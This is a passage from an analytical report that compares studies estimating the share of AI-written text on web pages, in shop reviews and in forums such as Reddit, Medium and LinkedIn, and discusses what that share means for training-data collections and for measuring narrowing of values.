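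An earlier version, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used one detector and reported that AI articles had come to outnumber human ones. The revised figures for the AI share are 3.3 percentage points lower on average. Because the share is so close to half, the choice of detector can determine whether AI or human articles appear to be the majority.

Graphite's sample of articles extends beyond news organizations and includes blog posts and listicles written to attract search traffic. The newspaper study described earlier found AI use in only about 9 percent of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. Most of that use was at small local outlets.

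A 2025 study of 900,000 pages by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, produced an even higher figure. It estimated that 74 percent of new webpages include AI content. A page can include AI content without being mostly AI-written, so this figure is not directly comparable with Graphite's. He and Govindan, who cite the Ahrefs study, argue that it and other earlier attempts to measure AI text on the web used either opaque methods or samples that do not represent the web as a whole.

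He and Govindan used 15 pages from each of 117,069 English websites to judge whether the site's informational text was mostly AI-written. The sites came from Common Crawl collections dated 2020 to 2026. Overall, 7.3 percent were mostly AI-written. The share was 2.0 percent among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 and 25.0 percent among those that first appeared in the first half of 2025. It then fell to 20.9 percent for the first half of 2026.

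The fall probably does not mean that people have been building fewer AI sites. He and Govindan's system misses sites made with several of the newest models, and only 2,839 of the sites they judged date from the first half of 2026. They present their figures as lower bounds.

| Study | What it counts | Text examined | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with any AI-written or substantially AI-edited text | Main text of at least 500 characters, all languages | Open Pangram model and Binoculars, with error correction | About 24% of all pages, August 2026 |
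| Pew Research Center | Pages with significant signs of AI writing or editing | Whole body of English pages | Open Pangram model | 10% of all pages and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | AI-written or AI-assisted pages | Longest English paragraph of at least 100 words | Pangram v3 | About 35% of newly archived pages, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | Articles whose text is mostly AI-written or AI-assisted | English articles of at least 100 words | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About 50% of new articles since early 2025 |
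| He and Govindan | Sites whose text is mostly AI-written | 15 pages of English prose per site | Binoculars | 25.0% of sites first archived in early 2025 |

Among He and Govindan's sites, about 80 percent of the mostly AI-written ones had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 60 percent of the others, which suggests one reason people publish this text. Many of the mostly AI-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics. But 18 sites sharing a single advertising account had published more than 290,000 posts, and each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs.

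### What people are likely to see

None of these studies measured what people read, so the evidence on the viewed share is indirect. PageRank can approximate it by estimating how much time an imaginary surfer who follows links at random would spend on each domain. Across all 71 crawls, the most central group of domains held about 4 percent of the pages but would receive 30 percent of the surfer's time. Weighting Visokay and colleagues' August 2026 estimates by these average shares of time gives a rough figure of 16 to 21 percent, compared with 24 percent when weighting by pages. Real people do not choose links at random, and they spend much of their time in apps and on social media sites that Common Crawl does not reach.

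Search results give another rough estimate. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, using titles from the instruction site wikiHow. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6 percent were mostly AI-written. At least one such site appeared in the top 10 results for 44 percent of the searches. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the rest, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

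More reassuringly, Graphite found that most AI-generated articles do not appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. This is compatible with He and Govindan's result, because the few AI articles that rank well could still turn up in many searches. The services also differ, and how-to questions are a natural target for people who mass-produce articles.

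### Why two estimates for English pages differ threefold

Pew estimated the share of all existing English pages written with AI at 10 percent in July 2026, and Visokay and colleagues estimated it at 32.8 percent in August. Both used Common Crawl and the open Pangram model. One month of growth would account for about 1 percentage point of the difference.

Detector error explains little of it. Pew Research Center found that the open model flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, which gives a false-positive rate. If its sensitivity is 72 percent, as on the RAID test collection, the correction formula from the previous section gives:

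true share = (10 − 1) / (72 − 1) ≈ 13 percent

Detector error could explain the whole gap only if the open model caught just 28 percent or so of the AI pages in Pew's sample. But if it also missed that many AI pages among the recent dated ones, Pew's figure of 35 percent for those pages would imply a true share above 100 percent, which is impossible.

The choice of pages affects the estimates more. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters, which made up 58 percent of the pages in their crawls. Pew reports no minimum length. If the same 58 percent applies to English pages and the shorter ones contain no AI text, Visokay and colleagues' 32.8 percent would fall to 19 percent of all English pages.

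Bilingual pages could account for a few more points. Visokay and colleagues' 32.8 percent is for English-only pages, and adding those that combine English with another language lowers it to about 28 percent. Pew's description of its method refers only to "English-language" pages, which might include some of these. Making both adjustments brings the estimates much closer:

| English pages, July or August 2026 | Share with AI text |
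|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages | 32.8% |
| With bilingual pages added | about 28% |
| With short pages also added and treated as human | about 16% |
| Pew's figure after correcting for detector error | about 13% |
| Pew's published figure | 10% |

Differences in what the studies count could explain most of the gap, but both adjustments in the table involve assumptions. If Pew's sample contains few bilingual or very short pages, much of the gap remains.

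Text extraction is another likely cause. Pew gave the detector all the text in the body of each page, including menus and legal notices. If a shop's page has 300 words of AI-written product description and 600 words of menus and legal notices, the detector may classify the page as human-written. Visokay and colleagues would have removed most of those 600 words before running the detector.

The results for old pages suggest that these choices affect how many pages the detector flags. On English-only pages from before 2022, the open model flagged between 2.5 and 7.9 percent of pages in each of Visokay and colleagues' six groups of domains. Weighting each group by its share of pages gives about 3 percent, or three times Pew's rate. Since people wrote nearly all of these pages, the difference must come from how the researchers selected pages, prepared the text or set the threshold, rather than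 from the amount of AI text on the web.

The thresholds differ too, though this probably matters less. Visokay and colleagues based theirs on a 1 percent false-positive rate in tests. Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2 on the model's 0-to-1 scale, a threshold chosen to match the results of Pangram 3.3, a stronger commercial detector. When Pew ran both on 62,370 pages, they gave similar overall shares and agreed on about 96 percent of individual pages. Much of that agreement would happen by chance when most pages are human, and the detectors scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because Pew chose the threshold to produce similar totals, the match does not confirm that 10 percent is correct, but it does suggest that a stronger detector would not have given a much higher figure for the same pages.

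In their own comparison with Pew, Visokay and colleagues estimate that the open model would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English pages if they skipped text extraction. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 percent, but 10 percent is below the range, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

The age of the pages can help test both estimates. If half of all English pages from after ChatGPT's release contain AI text, as Graphite finds for articles, then about two-thirds of the crawl must date from that period for 32.8 percent of the whole crawl to contain AI text. If the share among new pages is 35 percent, as Dolezal and colleagues found, 94 percent of the crawl must be that recent. That seems too high, unless many owners have rewritten older pages or the AI share of new pages has risen a lot since mid-2025. Pew's figures, 10 percent overall and 35 percent for new pages, would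 require only about 29 percent of pages to be that recent. A reliable count of new pages would help show which estimate is closer, but most pages do not carry a date.

Visokay and colleagues' sample is more relevant to training data, because developers generally want prose, not menus or nearly empty pages. Pew's sample is closer to what someone would find by opening English pages at random.

### A plateau in articles and faster growth overall

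Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has been level since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues report that the share of all pages has been growing faster since about the same time. These can both be true, because new pages keep replacing old ones:

yearly change in stock share = proportion of the crawl replaced each year × (AI share of the new pages − AI share of the pages they replace)

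If new pages replace 16 percent of the crawl each year, half of them contain AI text, and all the pages they replace are human-written, the share of the whole crawl containing AI text rises by 8 percentage points a year. This happens even though the share among new pages stays at half. The rise slows only when many of the pages dropping out of the crawl also contain AI text.

The plateau is even compatible with some acceleration. If we draw straight lines between the figures Axios gives for Graphite's study, the AI share of new articles averaged about 34 percent between February 2023 and January 2025, because it started near zero. It has been about 50 percent since then. If the same were true of all new pages, and the same proportion of pages were replaced each year, Visokay and colleagues' growth rate of 4.6 points a year would have risen to between 5.5 and 6.8, depending on how much AI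 text the replaced pages contained. Their estimate is 8.1, so the plateau can account for only part of the acceleration.

The rest could come from pages that Graphite does not count, such as product descriptions, company home pages and anything not in English. Some older pages may also have been rewritten with a chatbot without a change of date, which adds to the stock share without adding a new article. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, He and Govindan found that the later text was clearly more AI-like on 14 percent. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1 percent of the sites met the same test. Sites that switched to AI text also seem to publish faster. In the search sample, the typical mostly AI-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses after ChatGPT's release as before, while the typical other site had 0.7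 times as many.

Detector errors could also partly explain either trend. If Graphite's detectors increasingly miss text from newer models, a rising share of AI-written text could look level. This probably happened to He and Govindan's figures after mid-2025. However, Graphite uses different detectors, including one from Pangram, whose commercial product detected every page from the new Wix sites.

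The acceleration in AI-written text that Visokay and colleagues estimate depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates changed only once. When a pilot version of the analysis let the false-positive rate drift over time, it showed a recent decline instead of a rise. However, they think this version was so flexible that it could too easily attribute the increase in flagged text to detector mistakes.

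In Pew Research Center's study, the flagged share of .com pages rose from 3.8 percent in early 2024 to 5.5 percent in early 2025 and 9.4 percent in early 2026, so the yearly increase more than doubled. The two studies used different samples but the same open detector, so both would be affected if it became more likely to flag human text. Pew also checked with Pangram 3.3, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, and again found AI text increasing over time. The share therefore very likely kept growing rather than declining. Growth probably also accelerated, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain.

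### From the crawl to the training collection

Before training a model on web crawls, developers choose which crawls to use, extract the text, keep certain languages, remove low-quality and duplicate pages, and decide how often each source appears in training. Each of these steps can change the share of AI text in the training data.

Including older crawls lowers the AI share. If a developer pooled pages from every crawl since 2019 and gave each year equal weight, Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 6 percent of the pages would contain AI text, compared with 24 percent in the latest crawl. But pooling also produces many copies of the same page, and removing them reverses some of this effect. For example, if a human page appears in 40 crawls and a newer AI page in 4, then 4 of the 44 copies, or 9 percent, are AI text before deduplication. Afterward, one copy of each page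 remains and the AI share is 50 percent. Real collections would change less, but deduplication across crawls should generally raise the AI share because long-lived pages are mostly human.

Removing exact duplicates within a single crawl eliminates repeated human text, such as legal notices and syndicated articles, and any AI text that someone posts repeatedly. It would not remove thousands of AI articles that cover the same subject in different words. The owner of the 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts could therefore still contribute a lot of text to a deduplicated collection.

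Filtering a crawl by language and length probably raises the share of pages with AI text. That share is about 24 percent without filtering, about 33 percent among English-only pages, and about 30 percent among pages of at least 300 words. Long pages also supply more of the tokens. If pages in Visokay and colleagues' three length groups average 100, 225 and 900 words (invented but plausible numbers), pages with AI text contain about 28 percent of all words. People still wrote some of those words, since a page counts even if a model only edited it. The researchers also assumed that their detectors miss AI text equally often at every length. If the detectors miss more of it on short pages, the real difference between long and short pages is smaller.

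He and Govindan provide the best available evidence about quality filters. They applied the filter made for Dolma, an open collection of training text. The filter drops lines that do not end in punctuation, then rejects pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. In their Common Crawl sample, it removed about 15 percent of the pages that had at least 200 tokens of English. They also discarded pages that mostly repeated other pages on the same site.

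All of He and Govindan's site figures cover only pages that passed a filter for signs of broken or repetitive text. Even among sites with 15 pages that passed, a quarter of those first archived in early 2025 were mostly AI-written. This is not surprising, because language models usually write complete, well-punctuated sentences. He and Govindan did not run the detector on rejected pages, so their results do not show whether the filter removes human pages more often than AI ones.

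Some developers instead use a trained model to score pages for quality, for example by how closely they resemble educational writing. Such a filter might favor fluent, well-organized AI text, and it might also reject the formulaic articles that people publish for search traffic. None of the five prevalence studies compared earlier tests either possibility. The closest evidence in them comes from He and Govindan, who cite research in which search systems built on neural networks ranked AI text above human text, while systems that match search terms did not. A neural network that scores quality could favor AI text in a similar way, but judging how well a page answers a search is a different task from judging whether it is good training material. A direct test would run the filter on matched pairs of human and AI pages and compare how many of each it keeps.

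A developer could try to avoid AI text by choosing sources instead of individual pages. The share is about 6 percent on .edu and .gov and 12 percent on the most central domains, so giving these more weight would help, but it would also favor institutions over small sites and individuals. Keeping only domains that existed before ChatGPT would be less effective, because 68 percent of the mostly AI-written sites in He and Govindan's search results already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. Some of these domains had changed hands. For example, the old address of the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, now hosts generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos.

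Publishers can also block crawlers, which raises the AI share of a crawl if the sites that block them have less AI text than average. Common Crawl already lacks these pages, so the estimates above include any effect so far. Visokay and colleagues' figures put a limit on how much further the share could rise. The most central domains hold 2.7 percent of pages, and if all of them blocked the crawler, the overall share of AI text would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. If every domain outside the two least central groups blocked it, the share would be no higher than 27.5 percent. The loss for training would be much more serious than the change in share suggests, because the crawl would lose the universities, national news outlets and government bodies whose pages contain the least AI text.

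## AI-written text in reviews and forums

University and government sites contain the least AI text, but they mostly publish the views of institutions. In reviews and forum posts, people say in their own words whether a landlord treated them fairly, whether they should forgive a friend or whether a toaster was worth the money. A developer who wants the human-data anchor to preserve people's judgments as well as their prose needs text like these reviews and posts.

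Reviews and forum posts are some of the hardest text to check for AI writing because many are too short for detectors. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, report that the average review on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, is 33 words long, while the open Pangram model requires at least 50. Studies that use detectors therefore mostly cover longer texts, which people presumably ask chatbots to write more often than one-line replies.

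### Two estimates of AI-written shop reviews

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, July 2025) reports that Pangram's detector flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews, or 3 percent, as AI-written with high confidence. The reviews came from the front pages of 500 best-selling Amazon products. A competing detector vendor analyzed 75,000 reviews from Amazon, Best Buy and Walmart in late 2024, focusing on the Black Friday and Christmas seasons, and classified 31.5 percent as likely AI-written. Both companies benefit if people worry about AI text, so commercial interest does not explain the tenfold difference between their figures.

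Differences between the samples explain some of the gap. The competing vendor found more AI reviews during the holidays, when sellers have the most to gain from them. Spero looked only at front pages, which show the reviews that Amazon's system ranks highest, and there is evidence that readers give suspected AI reviews fewer "helpful" votes. If the system uses those votes, AI reviews would tend to appear on later pages.

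The thresholds also differ. The competing vendor counted every review that its detector scored at 50 percent or more, while Spero counted only high-confidence flags. A score of 50 percent does not mean that half of such reviews are AI-written unless the vendor has checked its scores against reviews of known authorship.

Detector errors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Suppose 3 percent of reviews are AI-written and the competing vendor's detector catches 90 percent of them. To flag 31.5 percent of all reviews, it would also have to wrongly flag about 30 percent of the human ones. If the true share is 31.5 percent, Pangram's detector must have missed about nine in ten AI reviews. Running both detectors on similar reviews from before ChatGPT would show how often each wrongly flags human reviews, but neither study includes such a test.

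### Yelp and Amazon before and after ChatGPT

Knight, Bart and Yang's *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (2025) includes a baseline from before ChatGPT. They ran ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products. Their data end in autumn 2023.

The share of Yelp reviews that ZeroGPT flagged as AI-written rose from about 1.5 percent before ChatGPT to a peak of 3.5 percent in March 2023, then settled at around 2.3 to 2.5 percent. On Amazon, it doubled from about 3 percent to 6 percent. The flags from before ChatGPT were probably nearly all false positives, so the rise is more informative than the level. Assuming that ZeroGPT detects 70 percent of AI reviews, the correction formula used earlier for web pages gives a true share of about 4.5 percent on Amazon and a little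 over 1 percent on Yelp. These figures are much closer to Spero's 3 percent than to 31.5 percent, but they come from an earlier period and from places the researchers chose because people there were likely to try ChatGPT.

Knight and colleagues also found that flagged and unflagged reviews had similar distributions of star ratings, which suggests that people were not using ChatGPT mainly to flood businesses with praise or complaints. False positives weaken this evidence. At a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent, about 1,200 of the 1,683 flagged Yelp reviews would have been written by people, so the flagged group would have roughly the same ratings as human reviews whatever the ratings in the AI-written ones.

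Flagged reviews from after ChatGPT's release received fewer "useful" votes on Yelp and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon. To find out why, the researchers showed people AI-written and human-written reviews, with labels that were sometimes false. Participants rated reviews lower when the label named ChatGPT as the author, but the actual author made no difference to the ratings. The penalty largely disappeared when the researchers described a review as based on a verified experience. Readers seem to care more about whether a real customer had the experience than about who wrote the review. This distinction also matters for an anchor, because a customer who asks a chatbot to write up a bad meal has still supplied a human judgment.

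### One-star reviews on Trustpilot

Lerman and colleagues looked for signs of AI-written fake reviews without using detectors. They reasoned that if people use language models to write fake reviews, the reviews on a site should change soon after models become cheaper or better. They picked ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a model, and compared reviews from the seven days before each date with reviews from the seven days after. Their dataset has more than 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews, about 2.8 million of them from these periods.

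Other events in the same weeks could also affect reviews, so the researchers needed a comparison group. Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it can link the review to a confirmed transaction or experience, and someone inventing reviews in bulk would find that hard to obtain. The researchers therefore subtracted the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones:

effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

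The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models, rather than price cuts, accounted for the change. The effect was strongest three to five days after an event. If the one-star increase applied evenly to individual reviews, it would mean roughly 1,900 extra one-star reviews among about 560,000 unverified ones.

The researchers think companies may be using AI to attack their competitors. They cannot estimate how many Trustpilot reviews are AI-written, because the method detects only changes in behavior around the ten release dates. A company that posted 50 fake reviews every week, before and after a release, would not affect the result. Trustpilot also removes about 6 percent of reviews as fake, and those were missing from the data.

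The evidence that language models wrote the extra negative reviews is indirect. Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more than human ones do, but they found no significant change in the reviews' similarity, length or total number. Verified and unverified ratings moved in parallel during the week before each event, so an existing trend is an unlikely explanation. Coincidence is harder to rule out because there were only ten dates. In two or three of those weeks, something unrelated could have prompted unverified reviewers to complain about thousands of companies at once, but the researchers calculated their margins of error as if companies were independent of each other.

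The comparison group of verified Trustpilot reviews may also contain AI text. In Spero's Amazon sample, 93 percent of the flagged reviews carried a "Verified Purchase" badge. Amazon and Trustpilot verify reviews differently, but if AI use also increased among Trustpilot's verified reviewers, the subtraction would understate the effect.

Spero's results on ratings point in the opposite direction. Of the Amazon reviews that Pangram flagged, 74 percent gave five stars and 10 percent gave one star, compared with 59 and 22 percent of the reviews it classified as human. Both patterns could be real. Amazon sellers gain directly from praise on a product's front page, while Lerman and colleagues raise the possibility that Trustpilot is better at removing companies' praise of themselves than their attacks on others. The two studies also measure different things, since Spero describes the reviews a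 detector flagged and Lerman and colleagues describe a change among all unverified reviews.

If AI reviews are more positive in one place and more negative in another, a developer can't fix the resulting bias by adjusting every rating in the same direction. These findings also don't amount to value narrowing, which concerns moral or political viewpoints rather than opinions of products such as cameras.

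### Medium, Quora and Reddit up to 2024

Forums contain more of the text in which people argue about right and wrong, and the amount of AI text varies enormously between them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on text from 12 language models, including human posts that a model had polished, so their figures cover both AI-written and AI-edited text. They applied it to about 2.4 million articles, answers and comments:

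| Platform | Flagged in January 2022 | Flagged at the end | End of data | False-positive rate on older human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (blog articles) | 1.77% | 37.03% | October 2024 | 1.82% |
| Quora (answers to questions) | 2.06% | 38.95% | October 2024 | 1.36% |
| Reddit (comments) | 1.31% | 2.45% | July 2024 | 1.70% |

The starting figures are close to the false-positive rates, as expected for a period before ChatGPT. On Reddit, subtracting the false-positive rate from the final figure leaves less than 1 percent. These figures are two years old and mainly useful for showing how much the platforms already differed.

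In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments from 51 subreddits (Reddit communities), covering 2022 to 2024. They ran Fast-DetectGPT on the 9 million comments with at least 250 tokens and counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.99. Lowering this threshold to 0.95 doubles the estimate, so the figures are better for comparing communities than for measuring the total.

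| Type of community | Share of all comments examined | Share of all flagged comments | Highest flagged share in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18.1% | 29.8% | 6.33% (r/askscience) |
| Social support | 50.3% | 26.7% | 7.69% (r/malefashionadvice) |
| Discussion | 16.1% | 20.8% | 1.28% (r/politics) |
| Identity | 6.8% | 17.8% | 8.46% (r/teenagers) |
| Chit-chat | 8.7% | 4.8% | 3.13% (r/funny) |

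The highest figure, nearly 9 percent in r/teenagers, is among the least reliable because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. The researchers read some of these early comments and found repetitive text without punctuation. They suggested that older text-generating programs had produced it, but careless typing by teenagers seems at least as likely.

In most types of community, flagged comments expressed more admiration and appreciation, which La Cava and colleagues call "status-giving", than human comments did. In several, they were also more supportive. In discussion communities, such as r/politics and r/changemyview, flagged comments expressed less conflict, offered less support to other members, and referred less often to things the writer had in common with them. These differences in tone don't establish a difference in viewpoint, since someone can defend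 an extreme position politely. But people show much of what they value through conflict and taking sides.

About 2 percent of active users wrote all the flagged comments, and around a fifth of what these users wrote was flagged. Their comments may have reached more readers than their numbers suggest. La Cava and colleagues compared votes for flagged and unflagged comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month, and found a consistent difference in 26. Flagged comments scored higher in 25 of those, including two months in r/politics shortly before the 2024 US election. The Reddit result includes at least one month from before ChatGPT's release, so something other than AI authorship must explain some of the extra votes. Sun and colleagues found the reverse on Medium, where articles classified as human-written received more likes and comments.

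Ibrahim and Zaki's newer data run to November 2025. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information, such as r/legaladvice, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. The share of posts that were AI-written rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones. They found no such difference in comments, whether they used Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars to detect AI text.

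This is a relative measure, so it cannot show how common AI text has become on Reddit. The result would be the same if AI posts had risen by 10 points in the hobby communities and 12 in the informational ones, or by 0 and 2. The finding is less certain for comments than for posts, because Fast-DetectGPT performed poorly on comments and Binoculars misses a lot of text from recent models.

### What people saw in 2026

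Pangram has since measured something close to the viewed share. Its browser extension checks posts as people scroll past them, and some users agreed to share their results. Between April and June 2026, it checked just over a million posts of at least 50 words on five platforms. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares that Pangram classified as fully AI-written:

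| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Most of the AI text that users saw on Reddit was in posts that start discussions. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Pangram classified 11.6 percent of these posts as AI-written and 98.1 percent of replies as human-written. The difference remained when Pangram compared posts and replies of similar length. Pangram attributes part of it to Reddit's spam rules, which remove accounts that post many automated replies but are less likely to catch someone who posts one long AI-written story.

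People on LinkedIn write under their own names, often to impress employers or clients. For years the site offered an AI writing tool in its posting window, although 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that the tool is no longer built into the post button. LinkedIn also announced in May 2026 that it would discourage AI content. The site has more than 1.3 billion registered users, according to Fortune (2026), so its posts would be a large source of text, but a poor guide to what its members would write unaided.

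People who install an AI detector are not typical readers. Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound because such people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. But the figures could also be too high. People may install a detector because they see an unusual amount of AI text, and those who work in technology or marketing may follow more accounts that produce it. 404 Media discloses that Pangram used to advertise with it. Until someone repeats the measurement with a random sample of users, the large differences between platforms are more reliable than any single percentage.

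### Whether arguments about values attract less AI text

AI text is plausibly less common where people argue about values than on commercial pages. A shop needs descriptions for a thousand products and gains nothing from writing them by hand. Someone who joins an argument about abortion or immigration usually wants to express their own view, and La Cava and colleagues suggest that this explains the low figures in discussion communities. If this is right, the most valuable part of the anchor is also the least contaminated.

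The peak of 1.28 percent in r/politics supports this idea, but La Cava and colleagues' other figures fit it less well. Discussion communities supplied 16 percent of the comments examined and 21 percent of those flagged. On average, a comment there was about 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as one in a support community. Both results can be true, because a peak describes one month in one subreddit, and a small subreddit can have a high peak without adding much to the total. Discussion communities rank last of the five types by peak but third by the average comment, behind identity and information-seeking communities.

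Even a clear result from 2024 would be weak evidence about 2026. The share of all web pages with AI text has probably grown faster since early 2025 than it did before, and models have become much better at imitating an ordinary forum post. Pangram's browser data are recent, but the published figures do not separate political posts from other posts. Some places where people argue about politics now have a lot of AI text. Pangram classified about 24 percent of X's long articles as fully AI-written and another 23 percent as AI-assisted or mixed, and PPC Land notes that the company has also tracked a rise in AI text in newspaper opinion pieces.

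Reviews also fit the hypothesis poorly. They are commercial text, but the better estimates of their AI-written share are only a few percent, lower than Pangram's figure for Reddit posts that start a discussion. The comparison is rough because the detectors and years differ, but having something to sell does not always lead to a high share of AI text.

The 2026 data better fit another explanation, that AI text is less common in conversation than in standalone writing. Replies on Reddit were almost entirely human, even though many must have been about practical subjects. People can answer a stranger's remark in a few sentences and have little reason to open a chatbot. If this holds for political subjects too, a developer would do better to collect replies than opening posts or essays. But that would favor quick reactions over carefully argued positions, and detectors are least reliable on short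 replies.

A proper test would run the same detector on 2021 and 2026 texts of the same length from r/changemyview, a product forum and online shops. The 2021 texts would show how often the detector wrongly flags each kind of writing.

Moderators also affect what a developer can collect. In *r/ADHD*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) started with 815,506 posts to a Reddit community for people with ADHD, written between January 2020 and November 2025, but had to exclude 44 percent because their writers had deleted them or someone had removed them. If moderators remove AI posts more often than human ones, an archive of surviving posts will contain a smaller share of AI posts than people originally submitted. It will also lack the human posts that broke a community's rules, which may include some of its least popular opinions.

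### Whether people have stopped posting

Reviews and forums can also become weaker sources of human text because people write less, which filtering out AI-written text can't fix. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a dispute with a neighbor may never describe it on a forum, so nobody there will reply about who was in the wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether activity in online forums has declined since ChatGPT's release. Ibrahim and Zaki compare five earlier studies. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25 percent relative to other websites after the release. Xue and colleagues (2026) put the average decline there at 14 percent, although an earlier version of their study had found only 2.6 percent. Gao and Hahn (2025) reported a decline of about 8 percent in 17 Reddit advice communities. Burtch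 and colleagues (2024) found no decline in Reddit's developer communities, and Koonchanok (2026) found none in a community for people preparing for a test.

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that all five lacked a suitable comparison. A forum may have been shrinking for years, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then wrongly attribute its continued decline to ChatGPT. They compared the 26 informational communities with the 90 hobby communities over the same months, assuming that a chatbot is a poor substitute for sharing a hobby with other people. They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and from December 2022 to May 2023, so that seasonal changes would cancel out.

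Posts to the informational communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the researchers rule out a decline of more than 3.4 percent. They calculate that the design could reliably detect only declines of about 14 percent or more, so they can rule out smaller declines only because the estimate was positive.

They then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, treating each as ChatGPT's release date. It should have found no effect, but it often found differences between types of community as large as the effects in the published studies. In their own results, posts to communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT's release compared with the hobby communities. The curiosity communities had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year, so the drop is not strong evidence that people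 had taken their questions to a chatbot.

The number of posts could have stayed stable while human posts declined if AI posts replaced them. Suppose the informational communities had 100 posts before ChatGPT and 96.6 afterward, the largest decline consistent with Ibrahim and Zaki's data. If human posts had fallen by 8.3 percent, Gao and Hahn's estimate, only 91.7 of the 96.6 would be human, and AI text would make up 5.1 percent of the total. The relative increase they found was only 2 to 3 points, so substitution on this scale is unlikely. But human posts could still have fallen by about 6 percent in the worst case. The calculation also combines post counts from ChatGPT's first six months with AI shares measured in 2024 and 2025.

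None of this rules out a real decline on Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki's tests show that types of Reddit community were drifting apart, and they criticize the Stack Overflow studies for their comparison groups, but they did not analyze Stack Overflow. Programming questions are also especially easy to take to a chatbot, since the person asking can run the code to check that it works. If Stack Overflow did lose a quarter of its activity, the loss to reliably human training data was mostly technical explanations, with few opinions about how to live.

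The communities where people discuss their personal lives matter more for values, and there are reasonable arguments both that people will keep posting in them and that they will turn to chatbots instead. Burtch and colleagues suggest that people go to these communities for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot cannot supply. The posts Liu and colleagues studied fit this explanation. In about 70 percent of 5,379 posts about managing time around phones and computers, members sought help from others, for example by asking for advice or whether anyone shared their experience. Gao and Hahn, however, point to research suggesting that people find it easier to confide in a machine because it does not judge them. If so, the most personal posts would disappear first.

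Ibrahim and Zaki could not settle this, because support communities and informational ones were already diverging before ChatGPT. Following individual accounts over time would help show who left and who stayed. They chose not to collect those histories because their sample includes forums for grieving people and survivors of abuse, where tracking someone's posts could reveal who they are.

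## Whether model-written text expresses a narrower range of values

AI text reduces the range of viewpoints in a training collection only if it expresses a narrower range than the human text it displaces. Value narrowing means that some moral or political viewpoints become rarer or disappear. It does not include a fall in variety of style or topic, which is what most published studies measure.

### Four things that can narrow

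Suppose someone asks a chatbot for 1,000 web pages about rent control, 500 in favor and 500 against, and every page has the same fluent, reasonable tone. Whether these pages are narrow depends on what a researcher measures:

| What can narrow | How researchers measure it | Result for the 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Overlap in words, phrases or short strings of letters | Narrow |
| Topic | Similarity of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content | Very narrow |
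| Stated opinion | Share of texts for, against or neutral on a question | As broad as two positions allow |
| Moral reasoning | Which values the texts appeal to, and how often | Depends on the arguments |

AI pages can express a narrower range of values than human pages on the same subject even when their stated opinions are more varied. Suppose AI pages are split evenly for and against rent control, and all 500 pages against it appeal to efficiency, while human opponents appeal to property rights, the duty to honor contracts and distrust of officials. A count of positions would miss the loss of most of the moral reasons for opposing rent control.

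Embeddings would also give a misleading picture of these pages, because they can score different ideas as similar. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of model answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The typical pair had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 out of a maximum of 1, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Embeddings can overstate diversity too. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), repeated AI revisions made a set of stories look slightly more diverse, apparently because the wording varied while the plots stayed the same.

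### Similarity and tone on web pages

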